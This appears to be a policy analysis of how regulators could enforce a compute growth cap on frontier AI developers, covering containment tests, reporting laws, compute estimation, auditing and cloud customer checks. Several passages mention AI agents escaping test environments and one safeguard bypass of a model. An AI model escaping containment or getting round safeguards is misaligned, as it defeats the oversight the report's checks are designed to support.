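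The size of the exception should also be limited. The AI Futures Project would begin with a safety share of about 5%, low enough that little harm would follow even if companies spent all of it on capabilities. For the developer in the example, an extra 5% would be 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP a year. If the developer spent all of that on capabilities, its research compute would grow by 5% in a year when its rivals' grew by 400%. Yet the extra compute could nearly double its safety work if safety currently uses about 6% of its research compute. Gan cites that share from Anthropic, though it covers only one week of 2026.

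Routine safety research should probably count toward the cap. Counting it takes compute from capability research, while exempting it may lead the developer to take compute from customers instead. Gan compares the two sources of compute by how much risk is reduced for a given loss of service to customers. Slowing capability research gives safety researchers more time before stronger models arrive, but it also makes customers wait longer for better models. In the main version of Gan's model, taking compute from customers is better unless capability research uses more than about 64% of a company's compute. Gan notes that at least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending goes to something other than paying customers. The model's risk figures are assumptions, so this is only a weak reason to count safety research.

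The condition on measurable improvement is the hardest to apply. Unlike a capital ratio, the result of a containment test depends partly on luck. Suppose agents escape in 8 of 20 attempts at the first inspection and in 5 of 20 at the next. The escape rate has fallen from 40% to 25%, but a drop that large could easily occur by chance. If they escape in 80 of 200 attempts and then in 50 of 200, the same drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. The regulator would have to run enough attempts to detect real progress each quarter, and vary them so that the developer couldn't simply train its agents to pass a familiar test.

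## Do regulators have the data and the powers to enforce a cap?

Regulators do not yet have the data or the powers to enforce a cap. Some learn when a developer's model crosses a compute threshold, but no regulator appears to receive a running total of the compute a developer uses, and none has a clear power to limit how fast that total grows. The data would be easier to get than the power, because developers can estimate their compute well enough for a cap if the regulator specifies the method. A power to cap one company would require a new law, with a procedure that stops officials from using the power against companies they dislike.

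### What developers must report today

The EU AI Act requires the most information about compute. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model meeting the 10^25 FLOP threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider must also keep technical documentation of the compute used for training and how long training took, which the Commission's AI Office can request.

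US state laws use compute mainly to decide which developers they cover. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. They place their main duties, such as publishing a safety framework, on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| Law | What the developer gives the authority | When | Strongest measure |
|---|---|---|---|
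| EU AI Act | Notice of a model at the threshold; documentation that includes training compute | Notice within two weeks, once per model; documentation on request | Restricting a model's sale in the EU or having it withdrawn; fines |
| California SB 53 | Reports of serious incidents; summaries of the risks from models used in-house | Incidents usually within 15 days; summaries every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
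| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Reports of serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Penalties of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

Illinois has a similar law to California's and New York's, SB 315. The Office of Rep. Trahan describes all three state laws as "closely related" frontier-safety statutes that the FRONTIER Act would largely displace. California and New York do not ask developers for their total compute, and nothing in the sponsors' description suggests that Illinois does.

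The US government came closer to collecting regular figures before 2025. Executive Order 14110 required the Commerce Department to obtain reports on the largest training runs and computing clusters. In September 2024, Commerce proposed a rule to make these reports quarterly. A company would have had to notify the department if it was carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations, had acquired a cluster able to perform more than 10^20 operations per second, or planned to do either within six months. The rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and it never took effect. AGORA, a database of AI laws, now marks the order as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

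Even that rule would not have produced the figures needed to enforce a cap. It would have required reports on individual large runs, so a developer could have greatly increased its smaller experiments without reporting them. The cluster reports would have shown how much computing power a company had, but not how much it used for research.

### Why threshold notices are not enough

Suppose a developer trains one model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP this year and uses another 10^26 on experiments and failed runs. Next year it trains two models of the same size and uses 4 × 10^26 on experiments. If it notifies the Commission of every model, the Commission will receive one notice this year and two next year. From each model's documentation, the Commission could work out that compute for finished models had doubled, but the developer's total compute would have risen by a factor of 2.7, from 3 × 10^26 to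 8 × 10^26 FLOP.

To enforce a cap on all research and training compute, as the previous section recommended, a regulator would need a return from the developer every quarter. It should state:

- how many chips of each type the developer used, whether it owned or rented them, and for how many hours;
- how it divided those hours between outside customers and everything else;
- the resulting total in FLOP, with the method and assumptions behind it; and
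- the compute that affiliates and contractors used on its behalf.

The first return would have to cover the previous four quarters as well, to give the regulator a base.

Proposed laws would already require similar records. The FRONTIER Act, now before the U.S. House of Representatives, would sort developers into tiers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months. Each developer would include its affiliates and repeat the calculation at the start of each month. A company near a tier's threshold would therefore need a rolling, group-wide account of its AI spending, though in dollars instead of FLOP.

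*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published in August 2026, would go further. It would require confidential quarterly filings modelled on those that listed companies make to investors. Developers would report how far AI systems had taken over their research, including the share of compute that went to autonomous work. They would also have four business days to report any material change between filings.

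A regulator can't enforce a cap if it knows only the share of research compute used for autonomous work. If that share rose from 20% to 30% while a developer's total research compute tripled, the compute used for autonomous work would grow by a factor of 4.5. But the regulator could easily add the total to the same form. It could also borrow the four-day rule and require a developer to report when it had used, say, 90% of its annual allowance.

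### Two ways to estimate training compute

A developer can estimate training compute from the model's design or from the hardware. The design method uses the formula given at the start, which multiplies six by the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens. It works well for pretraining, but it covers one run at a time. To get a company-wide total, a developer would have to add every experiment, failed run and round of reinforcement learning separately. An outsider would need to know each model's size and the amount of training data, which companies treat as trade secrets.

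The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

FLOP = chips × rated speed × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of a chip's rated speed that goes into useful arithmetic. It is well below 100% because chips wait for data from memory and other chips, and because large runs stop when parts fail.

Take a developer that runs 100,000 chips for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. Each chip is rated at 10^15 FLOP per second, about the speed of an Nvidia H100 working with 16-bit numbers, and utilization is 40%. The total is

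100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

If utilization is 30%, the total is only 2.3 × 10^26. Someone who knows the number of chips and the dates, but not the utilization, could easily be off by this much.

For a threshold, the error hardly matters, because this developer passes 10^26 FLOP at any utilization above 13%.

The error can make a cap ineffective. Suppose the developer's true utilization in the base period was 30%, but it claimed 40%. The regulator would set the limit at 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, and the developer could increase its real compute by a third before reaching it. At fivefold growth per year, that would take about two months.

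Current rules allow errors of this size. The Commission's 2025 guidelines for providers of general-purpose models accept either method, as long as the provider believes its estimate is accurate to within 30%. That margin is reasonable for deciding whether a model has passed 10^25 FLOP. Under a freeze, however, a developer could overstate its compute by the full margin in the base year and understate it by the full margin afterwards. If it reported the same total both times, its true compute could have risen from 70% to 130% of that total, an increase of 86%.

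A growth cap compares two totals, so the same proportional error in both does no harm. If a developer assumes 40% utilization in both years when the truth is 30%, both totals are a third too high, but the growth rate is correct. The regulator should therefore focus more on keeping the developer's assumption fixed than on finding the true utilization.

The simplest way is to leave utilization out. The regulator could multiply each chip's rated speed by the time the developer used it, as though chips always ran at full speed. In the example, this gives 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP at either utilization. Auditors would need to check only how many chips the developer used, of what type and for how long.

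A weakness of this method is that a developer could get a third more training from the same allowance by raising its utilization from 30% to 40%, and the cap would give it a reason to try. But utilization can't rise above 100% and in practice stays well below it, so this gain is limited, unlike the gain from adding chips every year. The regulator would also have to fix one rating for each type of chip. An H100 is rated about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a developer could otherwise use the higher rating in the base year and the lower one later to understate its growth.

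The design method is still useful as a check on the hardware method. By the design method, the model in the first section, with a trillion parameters and 50 trillion tokens, took 3 × 10^26 FLOP. If the hardware method gave 3.1 × 10^26 for the same period, the estimates would agree, leaving little compute for other work. If it gave 5 × 10^26, the developer would have to account for the other 2 × 10^26, which might have gone to ordinary experiments or to an undeclared model.

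### Who could check the developer's figures?

Outside auditors could check hardware figures with familiar methods, by comparing a developer's return with its chip purchases, rental contracts, electricity bills and the software logs that record which job ran on which chips. A developer would find it much harder to falsify all of these records consistently than to falsify one. The logs would be the most important for a cap, because purchases and electricity bills don't show how much computing went to research and how much to work for customers.

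AI safety auditing is a new industry. Americans for Responsible Innovation sees no healthy market for it yet and wants government examiners to do all the auditing at first. The FRONTIER Act would require an annual audit by a third party with no financial interest in the developer. The largest developers would also have to hire an "independent verification organization", a private assessor that is licensed by the Commerce Department and could inspect their unredacted records at any time.

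The developer would pay this assessor, which creates a conflict of interest. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, warns that such firms could become rubber stamps. ARI's blueprint would route fees through a fund run by the regulator, limit the share of an assessor's revenue that could come from one developer, and, in the final phase, have the government choose one of the two assessors for each type of risk. Counting compute leaves less room for leniency than judging a safety framework does, so these conflicts should matter less for the count than for the finding that triggers a cap.

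Evaluators who work inside the company would be harder to deceive than auditors who visit once a year. The news agency ANI reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had committed that month to admitting such evaluators, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to match the commitment. Both promises concern checks on safety practices, and neither company is known to have promised access for counting compute.

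Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Frontier Scenario*, a fictional account of the blueprint at work, describes how such access might help. In it, 10 to 12 federal examiners work permanently at a developer called Unicorn AI. Each quarter, the company files its figures on automated research and the examiners separately file their own estimates. A large difference between the two is a warning sign. The same procedure would work for a cap, since examiners who saw the schedule for the company's chips would probably notice an undeclared training run that used tens of thousands of them.

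Employees might also tell regulators when a developer's compute figures are false, since large runs involve many people. SB 53 already protects whistleblowers in California, but mainly employees whose work concerns the risk of serious safety incidents, and only when they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. An engineer who schedules training jobs might not qualify. A law that created a cap would need to extend the protection to anyone who reports that compute figures are false. The dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three employees in October shows why staff may hesitate even to speak to outside evaluators.

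Hardware could also help verify the count, though most methods other than checking where chips are remain at the research stage. Nvidia now requires some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its chips to prevent smuggling to China, according to Lau and colleagues. Location checks could help an auditor confirm that a developer had declared all its data centers, but they don't show what the chips compute.

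Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to check the computation itself. Each chip would occasionally store a short fingerprint of the model it was training. The developer would keep a record of every run, including the data and intermediate copies of the model. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and repeat small parts of the recorded training. If a chip held a fingerprint that matched nothing in the record, the chip had been used for undeclared work.

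No regulator uses secure logging on chips to detect hidden training. Such a system would also require a way to stop developers from acquiring chips without the logging. Inspectors could use it without trusting the developer's software, which makes it more useful for a treaty between rival countries than for a domestic cap. A regulator that can enter a developer's premises, question employees and bring criminal charges for false returns can probably start enforcing a domestic cap without it.

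### Could any authority order a cap today?

The European Commission has the broadest powers. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines (Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Office can commission independent evaluations with access to source code (Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). It can also punish a refusal to supply information as a separate offense and restrict a model's access to the European market, wherever the developer is based (The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*).

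The Commission could therefore demand most of the data needed for a cap, at least for the models it supervises, but it is doubtful that it could impose the cap itself. Article 93 of the AI Act lets it require measures to reduce a systemic risk in the EU when an evaluation has raised serious concern about that risk. A limit on the developer's future training might count as such a measure, but nobody has tested this, and the sanctions the article names apply to selling the model in Europe.

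An agreed cap is more plausible. The same article lets a provider offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. A developer that feared losing the European market could offer to freeze its training compute until it had fixed its security. An American developer might instead stop selling the model in Europe and keep training.

In the United States, no federal statute gives an official the power to cap a developer's compute. The administration nevertheless issued an export control directive on June 12, 2026, that effectively suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide, according to Sexton. Members of Congress from both parties questioned its legal basis, and a legal technology firm sued. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026).

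Export controls are a poor precedent for a cap. They restrict the transfer of technology to foreigners, so they can affect who uses a model. Extending them to training inside the United States, on American chips and by American employees, would be a much bigger legal step. The administration also opposes standing powers of this kind. Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before a new model's release, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

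The administration prefers voluntary agreements. An executive order from early June asks developers to submit advanced models for voluntary review before release. On September 29, Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and its reported terms do not mention a limit on compute. Still, a company that had already hired an external auditor could have it certify compute totals.

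California and New York can penalize a developer that breaks their laws, but those laws give no official the power to limit training. The penalties are also small for a company the size of Anthropic. It spent about $33 million a day on compute for research, training and internal use in the first half of 2026, so a $1 million penalty equals less than an hour of that spending.

### What the federal bills would add

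The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department stop training, but only for named models and only in an emergency. The fine for violating an order would be up to $10 million a day. That is less than a third of Anthropic's daily spending on research compute, so a company might accept the fine if it thought a delay would cost it more. The threat of prison is probably the stronger deterrent, since anyone who willfully violated an order could be sentenced to up to 10 years.

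Developers could use another clause of the bill to challenge a cap. It allows any federal official to restrict a developer's models because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the bill's emergency orders. A cap based on weak security might fall outside the clause because its justification is different. But a capped developer could argue that the regulator was really acting on a fear of catastrophe and had avoided the required procedure. A law that created a growth cap should state that the clause does not apply to the cap.

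Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, supports the bill but wants the government to have more tools for making companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent. A growth cap would be one such tool, though Fathom doesn't propose one.

The bill has made little progress. The U.S. House of Representatives referred it to two committees the day it was introduced. In September, Obernolte said he hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December on a combined package (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By December 1, Trahan was rewriting it instead. Her version would reportedly add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors, and would override only less strict state laws. Neither change would create a growth cap, but the disclosures could supply some of the data needed to enforce one.

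ARI's blueprint also includes an emergency power that would let a senior official immediately halt a developer's activities, including training. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The power would cover developers that had trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Like the FRONTIER Act's emergency power, it would be available too late to enforce a cap meant to respond to poor safeguards.

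The blueprint's ordinary rules may be more useful. Each developer would have to write the conditions for stopping development or deployment into its own safety framework, and the regulator would check that the framework met a federal minimum. If the developer and the regulator disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, the developer would stop until they resolved the dispute. In ARI's fictional scenario, federal testers find that a model is better at hacking than Unicorn AI had thought. The company gets a findings letter and has seven days to respond with a repair plan. Under its framework, it can't use the model in-house in the meantime.

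A growth cap could work the same way. The federal minimum could require every framework to include a promise not to increase training compute after a failed inspection. Congress would still have to pass the blueprint, but it would not need a separate law on caps. This would depart from ARI's general approach, because regulators in the scenario test finished models and do not license training runs.

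Other bills would collect more data or impose a much harsher restriction. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would require developers of models above 10^26 operations to give the Energy Department code, training data, model weights and design details on request (Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). The department could use these to estimate each model's training compute by the design method. The bill would allow developers to release a model only if they took part in government tests, but its reported terms include no cap on compute. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to maintain ways of shutting down their systems (WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026), which would help in an emergency but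 would not give regulators data on compute.

The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. During the pause, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, according to The Standard. That would rule out some repairs that a capped developer could make under a freeze. The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican Congress when its sponsors announced it, according to the Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) in the Los Angeles Times.

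The Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Lau and colleagues put them at 259 or more seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. In September, Trump dismissed the AI companies' own calls for regulation, so any law on caps would probably need his agreement, substantial Republican support or a new president.

Whichever agency enforced a cap would also need enough staff. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that evaluates models, has a budget of $15 million, and Sexton wants Congress to provide at least $100 million a year. The forum post *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* notes that the bill would demand a lot of one new under secretary, who would have 180 days to issue the required regulations and would then receive the developers' frameworks, audits and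 other reports. Checking quarterly compute returns from about a dozen companies would add only modestly to this work. Far more people would be needed to run the repeated security and containment tests required both to impose a cap and to lift it.

### Preventing selective use

An official can't easily use a rule that binds every large developer to hurt one of them, because the rule would burden its rivals too. A growth cap on a single developer lacks that protection, and it would depend on an official's finding.

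The June directive against Anthropic illustrates the danger. According to Sexton, it did not follow a systematic evaluation. Another company had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and told officials who had not taken part in earlier safety reviews. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities and faced no such order, and Anthropic had already fallen out with the Department of War. Sexton doesn't claim that the directive was a punishment, and the evidence doesn't settle whether it was. That month the administration also asked, but did not order, OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners. The government never explained why it lifted the controls on Fable 5 or what had made the model safe, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had treated the two companies alike.

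No one can test such suspicions while the criteria are secret. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish the framework the government uses for its voluntary reviews. If a failed review could lead to a cap, the government would have to publish it.

The most important safeguard is a fixed trigger. The law should name the failures that lead to a cap, such as agents escaping from a test environment in more than a stated share of attempts, and every large developer should face the same test. The regulator should also inspect them all on a common schedule or choose which to inspect at random. Otherwise, officials could apply the test fairly but give it only to companies they disliked. ARI's scenario also usefully has specialist teams test one type of risk across all developers, so the same people judge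 each company.

The developer also needs a hearing. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that receives a provisional order has 10 days to request one. The Secretary of Commerce must decide within 30 days of the request and show that adequate evidence supports the order. But the Secretary also chooses the hearing officer, so the official who issued the order controls the first review. A court can't intervene until the order becomes final, except on constitutional grounds, and can then overturn it only on limited grounds, such as arbitrariness.

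Those rules are for emergencies, and a growth cap rarely responds to one. The cap's effects build up over several quarters, so the regulator can hold the hearing first, as bank regulators must before they treat a bank with adequate capital as undercapitalized. An independent judge could preside. During a 90-day proceeding, a developer on the recent trend would increase its compute by about half. But if the regulator sets the base from the period before the inspection, as the previous section suggested, prolonging the case won't permanently raise the developer's allowance.

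A regulator can also show favoritism by failing to act. India's central bank left several weak banks out of its program despite large breaches, and an AI regulator might do the same for a company with friends in government. A hearing for the capped developer can't prevent that. The regulator should publish every test result that meets the trigger, with sensitive details removed, and give written reasons whenever it does not impose a cap. Congress and rival developers could then see when it had made an exception.

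## What could cloud providers' customer checks add?

When a developer rents chips, the cloud provider also keeps a record of the computing it supplies. A regulator could compare that record with the developer's own quarterly return, and could order the provider not to supply more than the cap allows. The record is reliable on how many chips a customer rented and for how long, but much less reliable on what the customer did with them. Developers that run their own data centers have no outside provider to keep such a record. Existing and proposed US rules on customer checks are aimed at foreign customers.

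### From identity check to supply limit

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules come from banking, where a bank must establish who its customers are and report certain transactions. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose similar duties for companies that rent out computing power on the scale that frontier AI needs. For a growth cap, a provider would take five steps:

1. Verify the customer's legal identity and who ultimately owns or controls it, so that a capped developer can't rent through a subsidiary with another name.
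2. Record how many chips of each type the customer uses, and for how many hours.
3. Flag jobs that look like large training runs.
4. Report the totals to the regulator every quarter, and any flagged job sooner.
5. Refuse capacity above a set amount if the regulator orders it to.

Suppose a developer declares 216 million chip-hours in its quarterly return, equivalent to 100,000 chips running around the clock for 90 days, but its cloud providers billed it for 240 million. If each chip is rated at 10^15 FLOP per second, the undeclared 24 million chip-hours could have supplied up to 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for a large training run. The developer would have to explain the gap, which may be innocent, since customers sometimes pay for chips that sit idle.

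Even if the totals matched, they would not show whether the developer had kept to the cap, because a bill for chip-hours doesn't separate research and training, which the cap would count, from serving customers.

### What a provider can see without reading customer data

Heim and colleagues interviewed six cloud companies and read the privacy policies of several more. The table shows their findings on what information a provider has and how easily a customer could falsify it.

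| Information | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Names, addresses, payment details | Yes | Often |
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, but the job would probably run more slowly |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | At some providers | Partly, at the same cost |
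| Code, training data and model settings | No | Not applicable |

The entry for the amount of compute is the most trustworthy and the one a cap needs most. A provider can use its billing records to calculate the measure suggested in the previous section, rated speed multiplied by time. The result is an upper limit on what the customer could have computed. Counters inside the chips can give a closer figure for the operations performed, but reading them may require special software and access to the customer's machines.

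It is harder to tell what kind of work a customer is doing. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run in 2024 to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of communication among the chips and little traffic to the internet. A provider could detect these features with written rules or a machine learning model. Heim and colleagues cite one classifier, trained on records of more than 3,000 jobs, that was 95% accurate at telling apart AI jobs involving ten types of model. Other classifiers did about as well on other kinds of large-scale computing, some using only data on power use.

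These results probably overstate how well the method would work in a commercial data center. The researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a few hardware setups and with fairly standard software, and nobody was trying to fool them. Even a 5% error rate could produce mostly false alarms. If a provider ran 1,000 large jobs in a month and ten were frontier training runs, a classifier that misclassified 5% of each kind would raise about 50 false alarms and catch nine or ten real cases. Heim and colleagues would therefore have customers declare what each large job is for, use the classifier to test the declarations, and have a person review doubtful cases.

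False alarms matter less under a cap, because the provider would already know which customer to watch. The greater difficulty is that a cap requires distinguishing a model answering customers' questions from one writing synthetic training data, which these classifiers were not built to do. The chips do much the same work in both cases. Reinforcement learning mixes this kind of work with training, and research experiments may be too small to stand out. Heim and colleagues thought providers could probably detect large pretraining runs and large-scale use of finished models, but their estimate predates the growth of reinforcement learning and may not cover it.

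Network traffic might help a little in telling customer use from synthetic data generation, because answers to customers leave the data center, while synthetic data can stay inside. But a developer could send out meaningless traffic to imitate customers, and some of its real customers may run their software in the same data center, so answers to them wouldn't leave it.

### Refusing capacity above the cap

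A cloud provider controls the machines, so it can easily cut off a customer. It can also reduce the customer's supply of computing power. Heim and colleagues rate this kind of enforcement as highly feasible. A provider cannot yet block one particular model without looking at the customer's code or data.

To keep the cap from restricting service to customers, the developer could rent chips for research and chips for serving customers under separate accounts. The provider would limit the research account to the developer's allowance. It could let the customer account grow, but without the fast connections that allow tens of thousands of chips to train one model together. This would make a hidden pretraining run difficult, but the developer could still generate training data on the customer account's chips, so auditors would have to examine how it used them.

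The provider also has a financial reason to be lenient, since strictly enforcing a cap could reduce its sales to one of its largest customers. The law would have to penalize providers that ignored an order or filed false records. It should also protect providers that obeyed an order from being sued for breach of contract.

### US rules are aimed at foreign customers

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American companies that rent out servers, storage and similar infrastructure to check their customers. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), the providers' two main duties would be to verify and record the identity of their foreign customers and to report transactions that could let a foreign person train a large AI model useful for cyberattacks. According to Arnold & Porter (2024), the identity checks originated in an order that President Trump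 signed on January 19, 2021. The reports on AI training came from President Biden's 2023 order.

Some of the details would suit a cap. Providers would have certified their checks every year, and Commerce could have assessed their compliance, as Wilson Sonsini explains. The duty to report covered training "by, for, or on behalf of" a foreign person, Cleary Gottlieb notes, so a customer could not have avoided it by hiring someone else to train the model. If foreign customers used American infrastructure for cyberattacks, Commerce could have made providers refuse them or set conditions on their accounts, according to Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' briefings.

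The proposal created no duties by itself, and Commerce does not appear to have finalized it. It left the definition of a large AI model to be completed later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*. The reports on AI training lost their legal basis when Trump revoked Biden's order.

Commerce has since introduced a narrower rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026. It is meant to stop companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo from renting advanced chips they are barred from buying. A supplier now needs a license if it knows its chips will go to a foreign data center that gives such a company more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100s, which is less than 1%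 of the 100,000 chips in the example above.

The rule makes chip suppliers responsible for their customers' customers. They must keep records of how a foreign data center checks its clients' identities and ownership, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if the data center won't provide enough information, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a violation. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule also applies when a client from a permitted country trains models for a company from a restricted one.

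It is uncertain whether Commerce has the authority for all of this. According to WilmerHale, the department used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, and it had supported a bill to give it the missing authority. That bill, the Remote Access Security Act, passed the House 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* reports that it had not passed the Senate by November 17.

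Another bill, the Chip Security Act, would have the Commerce Department require a way to verify where chips are, such as inspections, statements by the owner, or signals that a chip sends in reply to a ping. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026, and in November Congress was considering adding it to the annual defense bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". However, Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this. The defense bill's prospects were uncertain after the midterm elections, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026)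 expected difficult negotiations over spending and Iran.

None of these measures would cover an American developer that rents chips in the United States for its own models. Whether the 2024 proposal and the November rule apply depends on who the customer is. The committee's text of the Chip Security Act, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), applies to chips exported to a foreign country or transferred within one, so it would not help to find an undeclared data center in Texas.

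Customer checks could support a growth cap only if Congress extended them to domestic companies that rent large amounts of compute. Heim and colleagues recommended this extension in 2024, because an American developer's model can be as dangerous as a foreign one. Providers would also have to report each customer's total compute use instead of single large training runs, and the regulator would need the power to set a limit for a customer that had done nothing illegal.

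### Who rents and who owns

Customer checks would work best for developers that depend on outside suppliers for compute. The table groups some leading developers by their main source, though most use more than one.

| Main source of compute | Examples | Who holds the second record? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips rented from other companies | Anthropic, OpenAI | The cloud providers |
| Data centers built mainly for the company's own use | Meta, xAI | No outside provider |
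| The company's own cloud business | Google, Microsoft, Amazon | Another division of the same company |

When Heim and colleagues wrote, OpenAI relied on Microsoft, and Anthropic relied on Amazon and Google. Both have since added suppliers, so a regulator would have to collect several records for each. For the other companies in the table, there may be no independent record.

Heim and colleagues want the same duties to apply when a company supplies itself, so that it can't escape them by calling its use internal. Google's cloud division, for example, would report chip use by Google's AI researchers as it would an outside customer's. This would help somewhat, because a large cloud business already measures how much each team uses, and more employees would have to take part in a false report. But the same executives control both divisions, so the regulator could not treat their records as independent.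 It would have to rely mainly on the auditors and resident examiners discussed in the previous section.

Chip sellers could provide another check. The November rule already requires monthly reports on some exports to American-owned data centers in five countries, including Malaysia and Brazil. Each report must list the parties, their parent companies, the product, its computing power and the quantity. The regulator could use similar reports on domestic sales to estimate how many chips Meta or xAI had bought, though the reports wouldn't show how the companies used them. Google designs many of its own chips, so the manufacturer would have to report those.

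The checks would therefore make a cap easier to enforce against Anthropic than against Google, though the rule should treat developers equally. A regulator could compensate by sending more examiners to companies that supply their own compute.

### Why providers' reports should be pooled

Suppose providers must report any customer that uses more than 50,000 chips, and a developer rents 40,000 from each of three companies. No provider reports the developer, although it uses 120,000 in total. Banks face the same problem when customers split a large cash deposit into several small ones to avoid the report that US banks must file on deposits above $10,000. Heim and colleagues conclude that providers need a standard reporting format so that someone can add up each customer's chips across providers.

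The regulator should add up the figures that providers report, and every provider should identify customers by their ultimate parent company so that renting through affiliates doesn't change the total. The reports should also state which data center the chips are in, because cloud companies sometimes rent chips from each other and two of them might otherwise report the same chips.

A developer can also move a single large job between providers, so that each one does part of the training. Under a threshold, the regulator must therefore look at how fast a customer is computing as well as at each provider's total. Such moves matter less under a cap on all research and training compute, because every part of the job counts wherever the developer runs it.

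Foreign data centers are harder to include. In the mid-2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced AI chips, and National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes this largely to data centers serving Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the chips. If a cap counted only compute in the United States, developers could similarly avoid it by using data centers abroad. The November rule attaches conditions to American chips wherever they are, and Congress could likewise require foreign data centers to report a capped developer's use as a condition of receiving those chips. Either way, the developer would have to declare its foreign compute, and would commit an offense if it didn't.

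### What bank checks suggest about results and costs

Banks' failures under KYC rules show the risk of relying on a supplier alone to check its customers. Wells Fargo and TD Bank both had a duty to detect money laundering, but regulators found serious failings at each. A bank earns money from the customers it is supposed to question, and cloud providers would have the same conflict of interest. A determined criminal can also supply false documents.

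Providers' task should be easier than banks' in other ways. Tens of thousands of chips, which draw as much electricity as a town, are harder to hide than a money launderer's account among millions of others. Few customers rent on that scale, so a provider could investigate each of them closely, which a bank could not afford to do for every account. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers adopt the "enhanced due diligence" that banks use for high-risk customers, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a company's real owners.

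Costs should also be low because, unlike banks, which have to screen everyone, a provider could ignore any customer without enough chips to matter. It already keeps the billing records needed for counting. Classifying jobs and following up doubtful cases would cost more, which is a reason to require those steps only for customers under a cap and others the regulator has grounds to suspect.

### Privacy and competition

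Customers may object that monitoring reveals confidential work. A provider that studies how a customer's chips communicate might learn something about the design of the customer's model, even without seeing any code. The objection is weak for chip-hours, which the provider must record for billing anyway, and stronger for detailed data about each chip. A regulator could start with the billing records and ask for more only when they did not match the developer's return.

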